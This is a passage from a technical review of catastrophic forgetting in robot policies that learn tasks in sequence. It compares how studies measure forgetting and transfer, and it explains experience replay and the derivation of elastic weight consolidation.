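# Catastrophic forgetting in lifelong robot learning: experience replay, elastic weight consolidation and parameter isolation compared

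## Forgetting when one robot policy learns tasks in sequence, and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks when a neural network trains on later ones. It is an obstacle to building robots that keep learning new skills after they leave the factory. For example, a robot arm that learns to stack bowls and then to fold towels may afterwards fumble the bowls, even though the arm, the bowls and the kitchen haven't changed. This happens because both skills depend on the same weights in the robot's *policy*, the network that maps what the robot senses and the task at hand to actions, and training on towels changed those weights.

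Three families of methods reduce forgetting. Experience replay (ER) mixes stored data from earlier tasks into training on the current one. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Parameter isolation gives each task weights that later tasks cannot change, and PackNet does this inside a single fixed-size network.

Which of these methods works best varies from one experiment to the next, and researchers disagree about how severe the forgetting is. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports resistance to forgetting in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large pretrained policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. But when Zhu, Hong and colleagues trained a VLA on five tasks in sequence with physical arms, in *Can Vision-Language-Action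 Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), it finished with 20 points out of 100 on the first task and none on the second. The disagreement comes partly from differences in the robots, tasks and training, and partly from differences in how the studies compute forgetting.

### The learning problem

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, defines the problem in a form that Zhu and colleagues later applied to physical arms almost unchanged. A robot meets $K$ tasks in order and must handle all of them with one policy, $\pi(a \mid s; T)$, which chooses an action $a$ from the current state $s$ and the task $T$. Each task consists of a distribution of starting states and a test that returns 1 when the goal holds and 0 otherwise. The robot's body, available actions, physics and time limit are the same for every task.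 After the $k$-th task, the aim is the highest average success over all $k$ tasks so far, with old and new tasks weighted equally.

The policy has to know which task to perform, and benchmarks supply this information in different ways. In LIBERO, it comes as a written instruction. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) introduced another simulated benchmark, in which each task has its own output layer on top of a shared network. Training on a new task does not change the older output layers, so even the unprotected baseline has a little parameter isolation.

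Forgetting is hard to prevent because the robot often cannot retrain on all its earlier data. *Continual Learning for Robotics*, a survey by Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues (2019), points out that if the robot could keep everything, shuffle it and retrain, this would be ordinary machine learning. The survey lists reasons why this is often impossible: someone may have discarded the original data or lost the legal right to use it, or the on-board computer may lack the storage or the processing power to retrain from the beginning each time. Researchers usually assume that some earlier data may still be available. In LIBERO's formulation, the earlier demonstrations are "not fully available", so a method can still store a small number of old examples and replay them.

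Most of the experiments train policies by *behaviour cloning*, supervised learning of actions from recorded demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task a number of times (50 per task in LIBERO), and the training adjusts the policy until its actions match the recorded ones. Over $k$ tasks the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{p=1}^{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D^p}\Big[\sum_t \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t};T^p),\,a_t\big)\Big],$$

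where $D^p$ is the set of demonstrations for task $p$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has sensed up to step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the person took, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch. The sum covers all the tasks, but the robot has full data only for the last term. *Sequential fine-tuning*, which means training on each task in turn with no protection, minimises that last term and ignores the rest.

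In *reinforcement learning*, the policy learns by trial and error instead of from demonstrations. It acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. On-policy methods update the policy using only actions that the current policy has just taken, while off-policy methods also reuse records of older attempts. In both cases, the robot stops practising bowl stacking once the towel task begins, so it no longer receives rewards for stacking bowls that could correct any drift.

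### Early evidence

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, long before robot learning of this kind, in a network that learned sums. According to the review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), the network first mastered 17 addition facts involving the number one, then trained on 17 involving two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network could not answer any of the old sums. The effect was named "catastrophic" because people who learn a second list of word pairs also lose some of the first, but gradually. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reported the same rapid loss of well-learned material in networks that studied items one after another. Their ability to tell studied items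 from new ones also worsened or changed erratically as they learned more.

French traced forgetting to the shared weights that let a network generalise from one example to the next, because learning something new can overwrite what those weights already store. His review also reports that in domains with a lot of regular structure, a network first trained on a random sample of the domain no longer suffered catastrophic interference when it learned more, presumably because the new examples resembled what it already knew. Large pretrained robot policies are in a roughly similar position, at least as long as the new tasks resemble the pretraining data.

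### How a step for one task harms another

Networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient $g_B$ of the loss on task B is the direction in weight space along which that loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\eta$ times $g_B$ the opposite way. For a small enough step the effect on an older task A is

$$L_A(\theta-\eta\, g_B)\;\approx\;L_A(\theta)\;-\;\eta\; g_A\cdot g_B .$$

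The change in the old loss is thus about minus the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. Training on B also lowers the loss on A if the gradients point roughly the same way, which makes the product positive, but raises it if they oppose each other, which makes the product negative. For example, in a network with two weights, where $g_A=(1,-2)$ and $g_B=(1,1)$, the dot product is $-1$, so a step of size 0.1 on B lowers the loss on B by about 0.2 and raises the loss on A by about 0.1.

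Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, define transfer between two training examples as a positive value of this product and interference as a negative value. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) extends the definition to whole tasks, with an expected value of zero for tasks that share no useful knowledge.

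A policy that has just finished learning A sits near a minimum of $L_A$, where $g_A$ is almost zero, so the first steps on B should do almost no harm. Once training on B has moved the weights away from that minimum, $g_A$ is no longer close to zero, and it points in the direction the weights have been moving. If the steps on B keep their general direction and $L_A$ curves upwards along it, the dot product in the formula turns negative and stays negative. Longer training on each new task should then cause more forgetting.

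Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, found that more passes over each task's data increased forgetting in a network that learned 20 tasks in turn, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass per task, the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks was 0.08. With five passes it was 0.40, and the final accuracy over all tasks fell from 0.53 to 0.43. The same network reached 0.89 with five passes over the same data in shuffled order, so the low accuracy came from learning the tasks in sequence. These are small image classifiers, but the same risk applies to behaviour cloning, where many passes are normal; LIBERO allows up to 50 per task.

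The dot product also explains why every remedy for forgetting has a drawback. If two tasks share no weights, it is zero, and neither task can harm or help the other. Riemer and colleagues describe a trade-off in which sharing more weights increases the potential for both transfer and interference. An older name for this tension is the *stability-plasticity dilemma*, where stability means keeping old skills and plasticity means being able to learn new ones.

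### Why control is fragile

A little forgetting can sharply reduce how often a manipulation policy succeeds, because the policy has to choose well many times in succession. In image classification, each extra mistake affects only one image. Suppose a manipulation task takes 100 steps and a single bad step ruins it. A policy that is right 99% of the time at each step completes the task with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 37%. If forgetting lowers the per-step rate to 98%, the probability falls to 13%, a drop of nearly two thirds.

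The calculation treats the steps as independent and every error as fatal. Real arms can sometimes miss a grasp and try again, which makes failure less likely than calculated. But a small error can also leave the arm in a position that no demonstration covered, where the next error is more likely. Liu and colleagues described lifelong learning for control as an open problem partly because even minor forgetting can compound over successive steps and end in total failure.

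A collapse in success is therefore poor evidence of how much knowledge the network has lost. Psychologists faced the same problem early on and borrowed a measure from human memory research called "savings", the time needed to relearn the old material. French reports that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often recover it after very little retraining, though later work found cases where the loss was deeper. The common measures for robots all depend on task performance, so a policy that needs only brief retraining can score the same as one that has to relearn the task from scratch.

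### Measuring what is lost

Nearly all the measures are calculated from a table of results that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed. After the policy trains on each task, the experimenter tests it on the tasks in the sequence. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after training on task $i$. In simulation, the score is usually a success rate over repeated attempts. Zhu and colleagues instead give partial credit on their physical arms. When the task is to stack one bowl on another, the policy earns one point each for approaching the bowl, lifting it, carrying it above the other bowl and leaving it stably in place. A policy that earns exactly the first three points on every attempt scores 75 out of 100 under this system, but would score zero if only finished tasks counted.

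An invented run with three tasks shows how the measures differ.

| | Success on task 1 | Success on task 2 | Success on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.8 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | |
| After training on task 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The *final average* is the mean of the bottom row, $(0.2+0.5+0.9)/3 = 0.53$. It is the simplest measure and the hardest to misread, but it doesn't distinguish skills the policy lost from skills it never learned.

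*Backward transfer* (BWT) compares each task's final score with its score just after the policy learned it:

$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\big(R_{K,j}-R_{j,j}\big).$$

In this example, the measure is $\big((0.2-0.8)+(0.5-0.7)\big)/2=-0.40$. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive value would mean that learning later tasks had improved performance on earlier ones. The average excludes the last task because no task follows it. Zhu and colleagues use this measure, on their scale of 0 to 100.

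The *forgetting* score in Continual World reverses the sign and takes the average over all the tasks, including the last:

$$F=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(R_{j,j}-R_{K,j}\big)=\frac{0.6+0.2+0}{3}=0.27 .$$

The last task always contributes zero, so $F$ is BWT with its sign reversed, multiplied by $(K-1)/K$. This makes $F$ smaller in magnitude than BWT by 5% in Continual World's main sequence of 20 tasks and by a third in a sequence of three.

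LIBERO's measure is *negative backward transfer* (NBT), where lower is better. For each task $k$ it averages the drop over every later checkpoint, and not just the final one:

$$\mathrm{NBT}_k=\frac{1}{K-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{K}\big(R_{k,k}-R_{i,k}\big).$$

Performance on task 1 had dropped by 0.4 after the second task and by 0.6 after the third, so its average drop is 0.5. Task 2 has only one later checkpoint, where the drop was 0.2. The mean of the two values is 0.35. The published formula divides by all $K$ tasks, but for the last task $K-k=0$ and the term is undefined. Setting that term to zero would lower the result to 0.23, so anyone comparing NBT figures between papers may need to check how the code handles it.

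Because NBT includes the intermediate checkpoints, it depends on when a skill is lost. If task 1 had stayed at 0.8 through the second task and fallen to 0.2 only after the third, its NBT would have been 0.3 instead of 0.5, while BWT and $F$ would have been the same. This sensitivity to timing is reasonable, since a robot has to work between training stages as well as after the last one. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) also reports "negative backward transfer", but computes it from the final checkpoint alone, which gives 0.40 for this run.

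The same policy, with the same robot and method, therefore has a forgetting score of 0.27, 0.35 or 0.40, depending on the measurement convention.

A more serious weakness of all these scores is that a policy can get a perfect score by barely learning after the first task. For example, a rigid policy might have a success rate of 0.8 on task 1 and 0.1 on each of the others throughout. Its BWT, NBT and forgetting score would all be zero. Its final average would be 0.33, well below the 0.53 of the forgetful policy, which is more useful even though it lost most of task 1. A forgetting score therefore means little without a measure of plasticity. Wołczyk and colleagues argue that the field has focused on forgetting at the expense of learning later tasks, and that existing methods reduce forgetting by suppressing further learning.

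### Three meanings of forward transfer

That second measure is usually called *forward transfer* (FWT), the effect of earlier learning on learning a new task. The robot studies use the term for three different quantities.

In LIBERO, forward transfer is the average success rate on the current task over 11 checkpoints saved during training on that task, from before the first pass through the data to after the fiftieth. Checkpoints after the best one are counted as having the best one's success rate. Policies that learn quickly and well therefore score higher, but the metric doesn't compare them with a policy that had no earlier tasks. An easy task produces a high score even if nothing transferred, so the metric is useful only for comparing methods on the same tasks.

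Continual World does include a comparison. Let $A$ be the average success over the whole training period for the task, which is the area under the learning curve, and let $A^b$ be the same quantity for a policy that trains on that task alone, from scratch. Then

$$\mathrm{FT}=\frac{A-A^b}{1-A^b}.$$

A value of 1 would mean perfect success from the start, and zero means that earlier tasks made no difference. Negative values mean that earlier tasks slowed learning. They can be large in magnitude when the reference policy learns quickly, because $A^b$ is then close to 1 and the denominator is small.

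Zhu and colleagues take the sequentially trained policy's score on each task when training on it ends, and subtract the score of a policy trained only on that task. The difference does not reflect how fast the policy learned. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) had used the same measure for image classifiers. In the robot study, both policies start from the same pretrained model, so the difference measures the effect of the earlier tasks and excludes that of pretraining.

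The three can disagree even about the sign. Suppose that on some new task an experienced policy averages 0.6 success during training and ends at 0.90, while a fresh one averages 0.5 and ends at 0.95. LIBERO's forward transfer is 0.6. Continual World's is $(0.6-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.2$, a clear benefit. By the method of the physical-robot study it is $-0.05$, a slight harm. All three are correct: the experienced policy learned faster and finished a little worse. (For Lopez-Paz and Ranzato the term meant something else again, namely performance on a task before any training on it, minus that of a randomly initialised network.)

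LIBERO also has a summary metric, the area under the curve (AUC), that combines learning and retention. For each task, it averages the forward transfer score with the success rates at all later checkpoints. If the policy in the table had averaged 0.6 while learning task 1, its AUC for that task would be $(0.6+0.4+0.2)/3=0.4$. The rigid policy's failure to learn tasks 2 and 3 lowers its AUC.

### The two reference points

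Experimenters usually compare a method with two references. The lower reference is sequential fine-tuning, which does nothing to prevent forgetting. The upper reference is *joint training*, in which the policy learns all tasks at once and so has no earlier tasks to forget. Liu and colleagues describe the two as a lower and an upper bound.

Neither sequential fine-tuning nor joint training is a strict bound on performance. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that large pretrained policies kept their old skills under sequential fine-tuning when they learned by on-policy reinforcement learning and updated only a small set of added weights. Wołczyk and colleagues found that PackNet beat joint training in Continual World, where tasks with different reward scales compete for one network when trained together. On physical arms, Zhu and colleagues found that replay beat joint training given the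 same total number of training steps. They attribute this to conflicting gradients when one network optimises very different tasks at once. Joint training removes the order of the tasks, but the gradients of two tasks can still have a negative dot product within a single batch.

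## Experience replay: how it works and what limits it

Experience replay approximates joint training but uses much less data. For example, while the robot learns to fold towels, it keeps training on a few of its old bowl-stacking demonstrations.

### Two kinds of replay buffer

"Experience replay" is also the name of an older technique with a different purpose. Off-policy reinforcement learning algorithms keep a buffer of the robot's attempts at the task it is currently learning. As Hafez, Immisch and colleagues (2023) explain in *Map-based experience replay*, the buffer usually holds the state, action, next state and reward for each step. Successive steps of one attempt are nearly identical, so training on random draws from the buffer gives more varied batches. The robot can also learn from the same attempt many times. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) note in *Experience Replay for Continual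 Learning* that research on these buffers has mostly aimed at learning single tasks from less data.

A buffer of this kind does not help a robot retain earlier tasks if the program empties it whenever the task changes, or if new records gradually replace the old ones. From here on, "replay" means training on data from earlier tasks.

In *Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026), a robot policy learned eight simulated tasks in sequence. Soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, replayed attempts at the current task, while a separate procedure rehearsed the earlier ones. Keeping data from old tasks in the algorithm's own buffer may not be enough. Wołczyk and colleagues found that this worked badly with soft actor-critic in Continual World.

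### The objective, and how close it comes to joint training

Suppose that a share $f$ of the training batches comes from the stored data $M$ and the rest from the current task $k$. This share is the *replay frequency*. Averaged over many steps, training then minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{ER}}(\theta)=(1-f)\,L_k(\theta)+f\,L_M(\theta),\qquad L_M(\theta)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(o,a,T)\in M}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o;T),a\big),$$

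where $L_k$ is the average loss on the current task, $L_M$ is the average loss on the stored examples, and $\ell$ is the behaviour-cloning loss on a single action. Many papers write the objective as the current loss plus $\alpha$ times the memory loss. Only the ratio of the two weights affects where the minimum lies, so the forms are equivalent when $\alpha=f/(1-f)$. A replay frequency of 0.2 corresponds to $\alpha=0.25$.

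If the buffer held all the earlier data, replay would be equivalent to joint training, according to *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023). The equivalence also requires batches that weight the tasks equally, and in practice they often don't. Joint training on five equally weighted tasks gives each a weight of 0.2. Replay that draws a fraction $f=0.2$ of each batch from the buffer gives the fifth task a weight of 0.8, sixteen times the 0.05 that each of the four old tasks gets. Equal weights at the $k$th task would need $f=(k-1)/k$, which is 0.8 at the fifth.

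A small amount of replay can still work, because the policy starts good at the old tasks and only needs correcting when it drifts. In the earlier example with two weights, the gradients were $g_A=(1,-2)$ on the old task and $g_B=(1,1)$ on the new one, and a step of size 0.1 on B alone raised the loss on A by about 0.1. If the stored data reproduce $g_A$ exactly and $f$ is 0.2, the average step follows $0.8\,g_B+0.2\,g_A=(1,\,0.4)$. The loss on A then falls by about 0.02, and the loss on B falls by about 0.14 instead of 0.2.

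The gradient on the stored data usually grows as the weights drift away from values that suit the old tasks, and training settles where the two weighted gradients cancel. With $f=0.2$, the gradient on the stored data is then four times as long as the gradient on the current task. The weighting hardly matters if some setting of the weights does well on every task, because both gradients can then shrink to almost zero. If the tasks conflict, the compromise favours the new one.

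### Filling the buffer and drawing from it

The experiments by Zhu and colleagues on physical arms show how the procedure works in detail. Each single-arm task has 500 demonstrations. The *buffer ratio*, which is the share of past data kept for replay, is 0.2. In the algorithm this is a share of one task's data, so the buffer holds about $0.2\times500=100$ episodes, however many tasks the robot has finished. After task $k$, every task so far keeps

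$$n_k=\max\big(1,\ \lfloor 500\times0.2/k\rfloor\big)$$

episodes. The program chooses them at random and drops the excess from the older tasks. While the robot learns task 5, the buffer therefore holds 25 episodes for each of the four old tasks.

Each training step uses a batch from either the buffer, with probability 0.2, or the new demonstrations. To keep 4,000 steps on new data, the researchers lengthen training to $4{,}000/0.8=5{,}000$ steps. About 1,000 of these use the buffer, so each of the four old tasks gets the equivalent of about 250 steps if their episodes are equally long. Zhu and colleagues stopped at ten tasks, but the same rule can be applied to more.

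| Task being learned | Stored episodes per old task | Share of each old task's data | Replay steps per old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 25 | 5% | 250 |
| 10 | 11 | 2.2% | 111 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.4% | 20 |

By task 50, the robot has two demonstrations left of how to stack bowls, and it spends 20 steps on them against 4,000 on the new task. (The main text of the paper defines the budget differently, as a fifth of all the episodes collected so far. Each old task would then keep 100 episodes indefinitely, and the buffer would grow with every task. Two studies with the same buffer ratio may therefore store very different amounts.)

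Dividing the space equally requires knowing when one task ends and the next begins. *Reservoir sampling* works without this information. Once a buffer with $m$ slots is full, the program picks a random whole number from 1 to $n$ when the $n$-th item arrives. If the number is $m$ or less, the new item overwrites the slot with that number; otherwise the program discards the item. Every item seen so far then has the same chance, $m/n$, of being in the buffer. However, a task can lose all its items by chance. With 100 slots and 50 tasks of equal size, each task has two episodes in the buffer on average, but the chance that a given task has none is about $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, so on average six or seven of the 50 tasks would have no protection.

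Zhu and colleagues store whole episodes, which keeps the steps of each movement in order. Rolnick and colleagues also store or discard each stretch of experience as a unit, because their algorithm can't train on fragments. A policy that needs only short excerpts could use the same space to store excerpts from more episodes. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so 1,000 frames taken from 100 episodes cover more situations than 1,000 consecutive frames from a few. Hafez and colleagues reduced this redundancy by merging similar states into one record, which cut memory use by 40–80% in four simulated control tasks with little loss of performance. They used a within-task buffer, but old demonstrations contain similar repetition.

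Batches can also mix old and new data. In LIBERO, Liu and colleagues add 32 replayed examples to every batch of 32 new ones, which doubles the data processed at each step but leaves the number of steps unchanged. They describe the buffer as holding up to 1,000 "trajectories" from each task, but each task has only 50 demonstrations, so the term presumably refers to short excerpts from them.

### Learning from very few examples

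With so few stored examples, a network might memorise them. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, tested this with image classifiers that saw each new example only once. On a sequence of 17 tasks with five classes each, sequential fine-tuning ended with an average accuracy of 40.6%. Storing one image per class raised it to 56.2%, and storing 13 raised it to 68.5%, about the same as joint training (68.3%). Reservoir sampling reached only 53.1% with one image per class, because it sometimes lost whole classes, but with 13 it was the best of the four storage rules they compared.

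To find out why such a small memory helped, Chaudhry and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, stored ten of them, and then trained it on the same digits rotated to a different angle. The network memorised the ten, and its loss on them fell to almost zero. Training on the ten stored digits alone cut its accuracy on the first task from 85% to 40%. But when the network trained on the stored and new digits together, it kept more of that accuracy than when it trained on the new digits alone. The researchers conclude that the new data keep the network from overfitting to the memory, provided the tasks are related. When the rotation made the tasks conflict, as when an upside-down 2 looks like a 5, adding the new digits made the forgetting worse, and accuracy on the first task fell to 30%.

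This suggests that replaying a few demonstrations may work well when a robot's tasks share objects and movements, and less well when similar scenes call for different actions. The evidence is indirect, though, because each classifier saw its new data only once, while robot policies often train on theirs many times. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, each batch contains 128 examples, so 1,000 replay steps draw 128,000 examples from about 100 episodes. That is nearly 1,300 per episode for every new task, and an episode kept in memory from the first task to the fiftieth would supply more than 60,000.

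A small buffer can also miss situations altogether. If the bowl stood at the far edge of the table in 5% of the demonstrations, a random sample of 100 episodes would almost certainly include at least one of these, but a sample of 25 would have a 28% chance of including none ($0.95^{25}$), and a sample of two would have a 90% chance. Similar gaps can occur within a movement if the buffer stores separate frames. A grasp that takes up 2% of an episode gets about ten frames in a buffer of 500, even though the whole task depends on it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this problem "phase starvation" in *PHASER*.

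Storing more data does not always help, however. *ACCRUE* (2026), a study of pretrained robot policies that learn by off-policy reinforcement learning, found that 10 to 20 stored episodes per finished task were too few to preserve earlier behaviour, but that 100 worked better than 200.

### Replaying what the policy used to do

In reinforcement learning, the stored actions came from an older version of the policy, so the rewards that followed them don't directly measure how well the current version would perform. Behaviour cloning avoids this problem because a person's demonstration remains a correct target no matter how the policy changes.

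Rolnick and colleagues deal with it in a method called CLEAR, which learns from equal amounts of new and replayed experience. For replayed steps, it scales the updates by how likely the current policy is to take the stored action, relative to the old policy, up to a limit. It also stores the probabilities $\mu(a\mid h)$ that the old policy gave to each action $a$ in situation $h$, and adds a cloning penalty

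$$L_{\mathrm{clone}}=\sum_a \mu(a\mid h)\,\log\frac{\mu(a\mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)} .$$

The penalty is zero when the current policy $\pi_\theta$ gives every action the same probability as the old policy did. It becomes large when the current policy has almost stopped taking an action that the old policy often took. A similar term keeps the network's estimates of future reward close to the stored ones.

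"Experience Replay for Continual Learning" (Rolnick et al., 2019) tested CLEAR, which combines replay with behavioural cloning, on three tasks in simulated 3D mazes. On the hardest, a puzzle with keys and doors, the average score over the whole of training was 10.9 with no protection, 16.6 with replay alone and 18.1 with replay and cloning. Training on all three tasks at once gave 20.6. Training entirely on replayed data gave 13.4, so the policy also needed fresh experience. Storing only about one frame in 200 in the buffer also gave 18.1, with slightly more forgetting. However, training returned to each task repeatedly, and a robot that never returns to an old task would depend more heavily on its buffer.

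Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, apply a similar idea to supervised learning. Alongside each stored input $x$, their method, Dark Experience Replay, keeps the network's raw output $z$ from the time of storage. It then minimises

$$L_k(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim M}\big[\lVert z-h_\theta(x)\rVert^2\big],$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the current raw output. The stored output carries more information than the correct answer alone. For an image classifier, it records that a certain 2 looked a little like a 3. For a robot policy that outputs a distribution over actions, it could record that two ways of grasping a cup were almost equally good, where the demonstration shows only one.

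Old outputs can also be wrong, particularly if the program saved them early in training or just after a change of task, so a variant called DER++ also trains on the correct answers. CLEAR has a related weakness. Rolnick and colleagues acknowledge that holding the policy to its old action probabilities could harm performance if the available actions change between tasks.

### Generating the old data

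A robot can also generate its rehearsal data. *Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2020) describes a method in which a second network learns to produce data like those of the current task, and later produces imitations for the main network to rehearse. If the second network learns the tasks one after another, it can forget them too, and the imitations get worse.

Tharwat and colleagues avoid this with a fixed *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot would observe after each action. The robot policy is also fixed, and only a small module learns. The module steers the policy by setting the noise that the policy turns into actions. To rehearse an old task, the world model generates the rest of an attempt from a stored first frame. A penalty then keeps the module's outputs in those generated situations close to its earlier ones.

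When the module learned eight simulated tasks in sequence without rehearsal, its success on a learned task later fell by an average of 78 points. Rehearsing on about 59,000 stored frames reduced the loss to 11.6 points, and rehearsing on attempts generated from about 400 first frames reduced it to 8.3. Average success at the end was almost the same for both methods, at 74% and 75%. Rehearsing on the first frames alone left a loss of 52.5 points, so rehearsal needs situations from throughout the task.

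The generated attempts were otherwise poor training data. Policies that learned the eight tasks from the world model's versions of the demonstrations succeeded 20% of the time, against 75% for policies that learned from the real ones. The generated attempts were still good enough for rehearsal because the earlier version of the module supplied the correct answers, so the frames only had to resemble situations from the old tasks. The researchers' comparison of frame counts overstates the storage saving because it leaves out the world model, which the robot must also store.

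### Storage, computation and the right to keep data

Demonstrations often need little storage. The full dataset of Zhu and colleagues has 4,000 demonstrations from four cameras and takes up 35 GB, or about 9 MB each, so a buffer of 100 episodes needs less than 1 GB. Keeping all 500 demonstrations from each of 50 tasks would take about 220 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. Reinforcement learning can need far more, because the robot produces data constantly. The longest maze experiments by Rolnick and colleagues ran for 900 million frames. Zhu and colleagues still list growing storage as a limitation over a long deployment. In their experiments, the buffer was a list of pointers into the original datasets, so dropping an episode from it freed no space.

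Large policies also have to process the old images again every time they replay them. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes storing compact encodings of the observations instead, which reduces both storage and computation. But encodings go out of date as the policy changes, so the method recomputes part of them with the current policy during replay.

Replay adds a modest amount of training: 25% more steps per task in the physical-arm experiments, and about a third more time than sequential fine-tuning in the image experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues. At 4,000 steps per task, retraining from the beginning would take 200,000 steps at the fiftieth task, compared with 5,000 for replay. Replay needs so few steps only because it gives the old tasks so little weight. Weighting all fifty tasks equally would require a replay frequency of 0.98, and with 4,000 steps on new data,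 the total would again be 200,000.

Robots are sometimes not allowed to keep old data. A household robot's cameras record people and their belongings, and a factory's demonstrations may show confidential products. If a customer can demand deletion, the buffer can lose all its data for a task. Storing encodings or generating data reduces the risk of exposing this information, but encodings may still reveal what the cameras saw, and a generator can reproduce parts of its training images. Even the method of Tharwat and colleagues keeps real first frames from each task. Where storing data is impossible, Rolnick and colleagues suggest methods that protect the weights instead.

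### No guarantee for the old tasks

Replay lowers the average loss on the stored examples, but its objective does not limit the loss on the rest of an old task. The policy can match all 25 remaining demonstrations of bowl stacking and still fail when the bowl is in a different place. The average can also fall while the loss on one task rises, if the others improve enough. Because errors compound, even a small loss on recorded actions does not ensure success. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues more generally that rehearsal protects only as much of the earlier learning as the stored or generated experience preserves.

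Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's Gradient Episodic Memory is stricter than plain replay because it uses stored examples to block any step that would raise the loss on earlier tasks. A version that needs less computation checks the dot product between the new gradient and the gradient on the memory, and removes the conflicting part of the step if the product is negative. Plain replay averages the two gradients, so a single step can still make an old task worse. Yet when Chaudhry and colleagues compared plain replay with the lower-computation version on the 17-task sequence, plain replay reached 68.5% accuracy against 63.1% at 13 images per class. They found that the gradient-correcting method learned too little from the stored examples because it used them only to correct steps and never trained on them directly. Its constraint also covers only the examples in memory, so it can't protect performance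 in situations that the buffer has lost.

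## Elastic weight consolidation: the derivation and its approximations

Once training on a task has ended, EWC no longer needs the demonstrations, but it keeps two numbers for every weight in the policy: the weight's value at the end of that task and an estimate of how much the task depends on it. When a robot that has learned to stack bowls starts learning to fold towels, a penalty holds each weight near its bowl-stacking value, more tightly the higher the estimate. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and compared the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight. They expected it to leave room for new tasks because many settings of a large network's weights perform equally well, so a setting that suits the new task probably lies close to the old setting.

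### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. This suits behaviour cloning when the policy assigns a probability to each action. The loss is then the negative log probability of the recorded actions, so minimising it makes those actions as probable as possible.

Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the data for an old task and a new one. If the two datasets are independent once the weights are known, Bayes' rule gives

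$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)+\text{constant}.$$

The left side is what the robot would maximise if it had both datasets. On the right, the first term is minus the loss on task B, which the robot can compute. The other term is the *posterior* after task A, which is how plausible each setting of the weights is given A's data. It serves as the prior for task B and contains all the information about A that the robot needs, so a robot that could store it exactly would lose nothing by learning the tasks in sequence.

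No robot can store it exactly, because it is a function of every weight in the network at once. EWC replaces it with a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*_A$, the weights at the end of task A. If those weights are at a minimum, the slope there is zero, and the leading term that remains is quadratic:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)\approx\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*_A)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*_A)+\text{constant},$$

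where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This is the *Laplace approximation*. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the remaining steps. When the policy fits task A almost perfectly, $H$ is roughly $N_A F$ plus a contribution from the original prior, where $N_A$ is the number of independent training examples and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. EWC ignores the prior's contribution and sets every entry of $F$ off the diagonal to zero.

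Keeping only the diagonal makes the method practical. For a policy with a million weights, the full matrix has a trillion entries and would take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each, while the diagonal takes up 4 megabytes.

### What the Fisher information measures

The Fisher information measures how sensitive the policy's output distribution is to each weight. Its diagonal entry for weight $i$ is

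$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\theta^*_A}(\cdot\mid s;T_A)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s;T_A)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta^*_A}.$$

The outer average is over states in the old data, and the inner average is over actions the trained policy would choose in each state, which may differ from the recorded ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose the Fisher information because it matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum but requires only first derivatives, which ordinary training already computes. Its diagonal entries also can't be negative, so moving a weight away from its old value never lowers the penalty.

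Suppose the action is a single number, and the policy outputs a bell curve over it with mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ and a fixed spread $\sigma$. The formula then simplifies to

$$F_i=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\left(\frac{\partial\mu_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

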